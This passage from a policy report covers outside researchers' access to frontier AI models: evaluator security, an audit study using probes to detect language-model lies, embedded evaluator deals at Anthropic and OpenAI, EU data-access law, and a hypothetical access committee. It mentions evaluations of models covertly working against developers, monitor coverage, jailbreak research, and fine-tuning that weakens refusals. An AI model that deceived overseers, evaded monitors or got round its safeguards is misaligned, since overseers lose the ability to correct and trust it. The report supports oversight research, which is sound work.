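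Charnock and colleagues think leaks by evaluators are unlikely and that precautions from other industries would deal with most of the risk. These precautions include accounts that expire automatically, supervised reading rooms, and logs of who opened which file. Running them takes up the time of company staff, who may have little experience of doing so.

Outside attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its API keys in March and used it to spend a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A university department with no security staff would probably be easier to break into.

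### How much access an audit needs

Debates about access are usually about how much of a model's internals an auditor may see. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor with less access could compensate with more data or computing power. They varied the number of internal layers the auditor could see, the number of queries or transcripts available, and the size of the probe the auditor trained to reach a verdict. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

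For the first task, they trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two categories, and used probes to estimate how differently each one treated two groups of people. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, provided the probe was reasonably large. Access to more of the classifier cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because unequal treatment shows up in a classifier's answers, so an auditor mostly needs more answers to measure it.

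The results were very different when the task was to catch a developer that passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The researchers scored each probe by how often it would rank a dishonest response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.50. Probes given only the answers of 1,500 further classifiers scored about 0.50, however many queries they had. Access to the classifiers' internals raised the score by about 0.19 on average.

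For lies by language models, the resources could partly replace one another:

| What the probe had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no activations | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one layer of activations | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one layer of activations | 0.98 |

Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a model from Mistral, so full access helped much more with the Mistral model. If a rule set researchers' access based on a trial on Gemma, they would have too little access to the Mistral model.

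The average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies the probes hadn't been trained on, even with all the data and full access.

These results support matching researchers' access to the question they are studying. A university team studying bias may need a large allowance of free queries, which uses some of the developer's computing power but reveals few secrets, whereas a team checking the developer's honesty needs access to the model's internals. The exact numbers may not hold for frontier models, because the classifiers took only five inputs each and the researchers knew the right answers in advance and could use them to train the probes, which a real auditor often can't do.

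### How developers came to let evaluators in

For most academics, special access means applying to a developer's own research programme. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run schemes that give outside researchers free API credit, and the company chooses who gets it. The credit pays for more queries, but it doesn't by itself provide a model without safeguards or access to a model's internals.

A few specialist organisations have negotiated much more access. METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025 using internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. When it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and publicly assessed Anthropic's reasons for the redactions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their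 most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. Each developer then decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July strengthened the case for giving evaluators access earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. An evaluator who gets an API key a week before launch cannot check that. Apollo would benefit from the arrangement it recommends, but its argument holds up well because companies use models internally before release, and approval at release comes too late to cover that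 use.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), outside experts responded within days with a letter that set conditions for such teams and had the backing of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

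### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

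Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed only secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

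If a new evaluator needs Anthropic's signature, Anthropic has editorial control over that evaluator, even if it intends the arrangement to be temporary. The worry about secrets is also legitimate, and the secrets are hard to separate from the findings. Another person told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge the risk. A new training method might be both the company's main advantage and the reason a model has become harder to control.

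### METR at Anthropic

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team employee-like access. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

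A report the following month gave an example of redaction in practice. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from 12 August and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

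For this report, Anthropic had a broad right to redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose that it had made cuts and whether any finding depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check METR's reasoning. Cotra (2026) had warned against this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that evaluators have no settled methods because the science of losing control of AI is so young, and that nobody can develop standards from judgements whose basis is secret. This is a strong argument for publishing more, though it doesn't answer Anthropic's point that some of the evidence could speed up its rivals.

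METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay is reasonable when a report reveals a weakness that the company needs time to fix, but it could also keep an awkward finding from being published until after a product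 launch.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a separate study of its monitoring is planned | Sets its own priorities within that run |
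| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

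Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a study that will give Transluce access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can't publish any results about such models, so the public will learn nothing from the study about the models that outsiders have the least chance to examine. The full findings go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. Transluce can request more access during the study and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

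Transluce says the pilot's access isn't comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot is much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI runs it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than oversight. The pilot still goes well beyond the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, which Goyal and colleagues say OpenAI limited to seven questions agreed in advance.

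### Problems that remain

The best-documented problem is that developers choose their own examiners. OpenAI selected all four assessors and can reject individual members of Transluce's team. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges doubts that METR's team would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

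It is much less clear that these ties have softened any findings. METR's published disagreement about the warning threshold is some evidence that they haven't, though we can't infer from one case what a less confident evaluator would do.

University researchers without a contract mostly have only ordinary accounts and open-weight models. None of the organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI have named as embedded evaluators is a university, and few academics could move into a company's offices for four months. Goyal and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, ran their audit study on their own classifiers and open-weight language models, not on the closed models that most concern regulators. The harm to research as a whole is hard to estimate, because developers don't have to publish the applications they reject and many researchers probably never apply.

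The fear of losing access after an unwelcome finding has the least direct evidence behind it. Evaluators do have an incentive to soften their reports. Transluce, for example, hopes to follow its six-week pilot with a larger study in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much access to allow after seeing the first report. But this doesn't prove that anyone has toned down a report, and outsiders would find little evidence of self-censorship. A safe harbour could protect researchers from lawsuits and suspended accounts, but it wouldn't oblige a developer to invite the same evaluator back.

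## Setting up and running an access committee

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers proposed four bodies that would advise developers on research access or make the decisions for them. None of the proposals goes into much detail, but two attempts to open social media companies' data to researchers show where such schemes tend to fail.

### Four proposals

Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors act as a backstop when a developer gives outsiders early access to a model. They left open who would appoint the board and why a developer would obey it.

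Liang and colleagues worked out a procedure the following year:

1. The developer announces which models are available and what research it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher submits two or three pages on the study's goals, the access and computing it needs, and how to manage its risks.
3. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, judge the study's scientific merit, its importance and its plan for avoiding harm. They can negotiate with the researcher over a different kind of access.
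4. The chairs recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the proposal.
5. The developer decides and, if it approves, provides the access.

The board would include academics, industry and civil society. Liang and colleagues thought the public wouldn't trust a board that developers dominated, but that a board without any developers might lose touch with reality. They didn't specify how to choose the first members, and they set no deadlines. Nobody could apply to study a model unless its developer announced it first.

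Shevlane imagined a central repository, a "GitHub for structured access", that would host models from many developers. The body running it would decide who could use which abilities of each model, and would monitor compliance. This would mostly help academic laboratories and small companies that can't afford to run their own secure service. A frontier developer would have to put its most valuable asset on a site that would be an attractive target for thieves, and Shevlane doesn't settle whether anyone could force it to.

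The multistakeholder body that Seger and colleagues proposed in 2023 would have the most power over individual requests. It would mediate them and set how deep each researcher's access went. They expected developers with too many applications to favour people they knew, or collaborators who served their market interests. Without the body, researchers would have only "independence by permissions", where they run their studies freely but the developer determines which studies are possible. Researchers may also not know what to ask for, because the developer has little reason to reveal what it knows about its model. Seger and colleagues suggested that Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI, might take this role, but they didn't specify the body's membership or how it would enforce its decisions.

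### Social Science One

In March 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through an academic's quiz app. Weeks later two American professors, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, set up Social Science One with Facebook to give researchers safer access to data.

The arrangement was close to an access committee. A group of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, look at the data Facebook held and choose which to offer. Other academics would then apply to use it. The Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, would organise the peer review, and charitable foundations would pay for the research. Facebook would have no right to approve papers before publication.

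The selection process worked, and in April 2019 the council announced grants to more than 60 researchers at 30 institutions. But Facebook, citing privacy law, didn't deliver the promised data, and that August the foundations threatened to pull out. The main dataset arrived in February 2020, almost two years after the launch. It covered about 38 million web links that people had shared, with random noise added to the figures to protect users' privacy. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had left about half of its American users out of the data, after an Italian researcher noticed that the figures didn't match a report the company had published.

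Facebook could restrict access without rejecting any researchers because it controlled delivery of the data, and the academics could not enforce a deadline or check that the data were complete.

Companies can also withdraw access they grant voluntarily. Twitter (now X) ended its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

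### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers non-public data for studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections. The duty applies to services that at least 10 percent of the EU's population use each month. There are now 28 such services, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

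A regulator selects the researchers. Each member state has an independent Digital Services Coordinator, and the decision always rests with the coordinator of the country where the platform is established, as the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains. For most platforms that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher applies to the deciding coordinator, or to the one at home, which forwards the application. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, ask only for what the study needs, study systemic risk in the EU, and publish their results free of charge.
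2. The coordinator has about 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which the platform must obey.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it lacks the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. The coordinator has another 15 days to answer. The law firm Matheson adds that the two sides may go to mediation, and that a platform may have to challenge the whole request in Ireland quickly or lose the chance.
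4. The researcher gets access on terms the coordinator sets. The coordinator can end it if the researcher no longer meets the conditions, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

The application portal opened on 28 October 2025. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). By 16 September, coordinators still hadn't approved any application for non-public data, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

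In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team, one of those rejected, applied on the portal's first day for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The application was refused on 19 February because it failed five of the seven criteria, including the easiest. Two Dutch universities employed the team, but it couldn't prove this because its documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. The Dutch regulator had also assessed the application, but its opinion was not binding.

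Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to treat an application as a legal case that their university brings, and to involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They accept that such sensitive data need strict safeguards. But an applicant could have corrected a missing translation in a week if told about it.

Researchers also have to guess what data exist. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but the rules on EUR-Lex don't require these to be exhaustive, and Bruns reports that the catalogues have so far been superficial. Researchers may ask for data that aren't listed.

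Even a legal duty to give researchers access takes time to enforce. The European Commission has fined X in a case that included researchers' access to public data. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that on 16 July the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out.

These rules now apply to one AI service, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers can therefore ask for OpenAI's internal data on the risks ChatGPT poses in the EU. But Article 40 is about data, so a coordinator probably could not use it to make OpenAI retrain a model or remove its safeguards for a study.

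### A committee with legal powers

Heron, the invented model from the approval procedure, went on sale without a fine-tuning option because of a failed biology test. Suppose the developer now wants to offer fine-tuning to hospitals. Three researchers at a small university suspect that training Heron on harmless hospital notes would also weaken its refusals. They can't test this with an ordinary account, so they apply to an access committee for the weights.

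The committee's power should come from the approval law, which could require developers of covered models to give access when the authority orders it. The Irish provisions in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009) are a useful pattern, because they let the regulator demand more information from an applicant before deciding. In the United States, a public official should formally issue the order, since courts are wary of laws that give government power to private people. To prevent the official from delaying, the law could make the committee's recommendation take effect after 14 days unless the official publishes reasons for rejecting it. The telephone subsidy programme that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025 works in much the same way.

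A committee of nine might have three AI researchers, two specialists in biological and computer security, two members from civil society and two people with industry experience. No single person should appoint them all. A national academy of sciences could choose the researchers and one industry member, the authority could choose the security specialists and the other industry member, and consumer and civil rights groups could choose the civil society members. Staggered three-year terms would make it harder for a new government to replace everyone at once.

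The developer would comment on each request in writing but wouldn't vote. Liang and colleagues made the developer one of the reviewers, partly so that it would take part willingly, but its willingness matters less if the law requires it to take part.

Members shouldn't hold shares in any covered developer or take money from one. They should sit out cases about a former employer for two years after leaving, and any request from a colleague, recent co-author or direct rival. Since few people know frontier models well, the committee could still take advice from experts with declared ties, provided they don't vote. In this case, one member left Heron's developer 14 months ago and another wrote a paper with one of the applicants last year, so both must sit out and seven members remain.

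The EU requires applicants to belong to a research organisation, which excludes journalists and independent researchers, though applicants don't have to be based in the EU. A committee could accept anyone an institution takes legal responsibility for. The three researchers qualify through their university. They forgot to attach its security policy, so the committee's staff give them a week to send it.

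### Judging merit and risk

Reviewers first read the proposal without the applicants' names. They ask whether the method could answer the question and whether the answer would matter. This study does well on both. The authority will soon have to decide whether hospitals may fine-tune Heron, and the team has already run the experiment on an open-weight model, where fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples cut refusals of dangerous requests from 97 to 70 percent. Liang and colleagues likewise thought results from smaller models should strengthen an application.

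The release could endanger the public if a version of Heron helped people make pathogens, and the developer if the weights leaked. The developer objects that the team could keep using open models. The reviewers disagree because Heron's refusals may be stronger or weaker than those of other models.

They then look for the least access that would answer the question, starting with the shallowest. The experiment has to change the model, so ordinary queries aren't enough, but the team can fine-tune it through a research interface without having the weights. The team also doesn't need to read Heron's answers about pathogens. A program on the developer's computers can mark whether each answer is a refusal and send back only the totals, while one of the committee's security specialists checks a sample. The committee recommends this narrower access, which is enough for the whole study.

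### Security, costs and publication

Each researcher gets a named account that expires when the project ends. The retrained copies of Heron stay on the developer's computers until the results are published, in case someone needs to check them, and the developer then deletes the copies. The terms also bar the developer from reading the team's data unless an alarm suggests misuse, because a developer that saw the results as they came in could train Heron to refuse the specific questions in the test.

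The team plans to test four amounts of training data with three kinds of notes, running each combination twice, for a total of 24 runs. At an invented price of $1,500 each, the runs would cost $36,000. A small university may not be able to afford that, and a developer that had to pay would have another reason to oppose large studies. A fund that all covered developers pay into could pay for the runs at cost.

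In the fifth week, an alarm goes off because one researcher has submitted 400 biology questions that weren't in the plan. The developer may suspend an account immediately but must tell the committee the same day, and the committee has three days to rule. The committee finds that the researcher loaded an old file by mistake, and restores access.

The finished study shows that fine-tuning Heron on 1,000 hospital notes cut its refusal rate from 98 to 74 percent. The authority gets the result at once. The developer has 30 days to comment on the draft and can ask the team to remove trade secrets. The committee settles any dispute over those requests. The developer can also ask for up to 90 days to fix a dangerous flaw. Here the committee refuses the extra time because customers can't fine-tune Heron yet, so they can't exploit the flaw.

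| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The team applies |
| 7 | Last day to supply missing documents |
| 21 | Last day for the developer to comment |
| 35 | The committee recommends fine-tuning through an interface |
| 49 | The order takes effect, since the official hasn't objected |
| 56 | Access begins, for 90 days |
| 149 | Access ends, after three extra days to make up for the suspension |
| 180 | The team sends its draft to the developer |
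| 210 | The team publishes |

If the committee had refused, the team could have asked for a new decision within 14 days from members who hadn't heard the case. The developer could challenge an order in court. An order to hand over weights should take effect only after the judge rules, because nobody can undo the handover, but hosted access can begin in the meantime.

### A safe harbour for researchers with ordinary accounts

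Many studies of released models need only an ordinary account, and sending them all to a committee would waste time. The obstacle to these studies is the developer's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, compared the policies of seven companies and found that the terms generally forbade the tests that reveal safety flaws, such as trying to get past a model's refusals. They knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures.

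They asked companies for two promises. One was a legal safe harbour, under which a company wouldn't sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The company couldn't be the only judge of good faith. The safe harbour would protect researchers from the company's lawsuits but not from criminal prosecution.

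The technical safe harbour is a promise not to penalise researchers' accounts. It could work in two ways:

- Before access, universities or nonprofits would approve researchers and give them traceable keys, and would answer for any misuse.
- After a suspension, the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days. Researchers who had registered their plans in advance could show that the suspicious activity was part of the study.

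Approval in advance prevents interruptions but leaves out people no institution will vouch for. Appeals are open to more people, but a 30-day wait would take up a third of a 90-day project. Longpre and colleagues also admit that companies could choose only a few partners and leave out their critics.

Adoption has been partial. OpenAI extended its legal promise to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, although the scope remained somewhat unclear. At that time Anthropic and Meta protected only security research and kept the sole right to judge whether researchers had acted in good faith. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering invited researchers up to $15,000 for finding new ways past its safeguards. That October US copyright officials rejected a request to let researchers get around technical locks to study bias in AI systems. The 2026 contracts with embedded assessors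 cover a handful of organisations. None of these steps gives an ordinary researcher an independent appeal after a suspension.

### Slowness, capture and leaks

Slowness is the most serious practical objection to an access committee, given the EU's record. Developers replace models within months, so a committee that took as long as the Irish regulator might approve studies of models that nobody uses any more.

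Legal documents, security arrangements and disputes with companies take much longer than reading the proposals. If a committee received 200 requests a year and three reviewers spent four hours on each, the reading would take 2,400 hours, less than two people's full-time jobs. To save time, a committee could publish a standard contract, let its chair approve requests that closely resemble earlier ones, and keep an approval valid when the developer replaces the model. Some of the EU's delay may be temporary. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied before much of the official guidance existed, and the official Brandstätter quotes said the process was improving.

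Developers could capture a committee by influencing who sits on it, but Facebook's example suggests they can get much the same result by controlling what they give researchers. The committee's staff should be able to check that the model researchers receive is the one the public uses. Heron's team could run a fixed set of questions through both versions and compare the answers.

Famous universities have an advantage even if nobody favours them, because they can afford the lawyers and security staff that a strict procedure requires. Removing names from proposals doesn't reduce this advantage. A shared secure computing service would help more, since small universities wouldn't have to build their own. The committee should also publish its approval rates by type of institution, so that outsiders could notice if the same few universities kept winning.

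The Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic's access to data, so the worry about leaks is reasonable. It is a good argument against sending model weights to dozens of universities, but a much weaker one against giving Heron's team access, since the team never holds the model or sees its dangerous answers. Readers of the published paper would learn that fine-tuning weakens refusals, which they can already learn from existing research.

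### What an advisory committee could do

A committee can only make recommendations unless the company is legally required to follow its decisions. According to *How to design an AI ethics board*, how much a board can achieve depends partly on its members' expertise, its resources, and whether its decisions bind the company.

An advisory committee needs no statute, so a few willing developers could set one up within months. Developers might also be more open with a body that can't give them orders. Advice would probably be enough for studies that a developer doesn't mind, such as a test of how well its model handles Welsh. Liang and colleagues expected the reviewers' discussion to change the developer's mind in some other cases, and a developer that overruled the board would have to do so publicly.

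Heron's developer, however, is about to sell fine-tuning to hospitals, so it would have little reason to help a team that might show the product to be unsafe. Liang and colleagues' procedure allows deferrals, so the developer could put off the request until after the launch without refusing it. Disclosing overruled recommendations wouldn't reveal much, because a deferral looks like ordinary caution.

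A voluntary scheme could close part of this gap if developers agreed by contract to answer each recommendation within 14 days, to treat silence as consent, and to let the committee publish how long each request had waited. Developers could still leave when the contract expired, much as X and Meta abandoned their research tools. Those with the most to hide might never sign.
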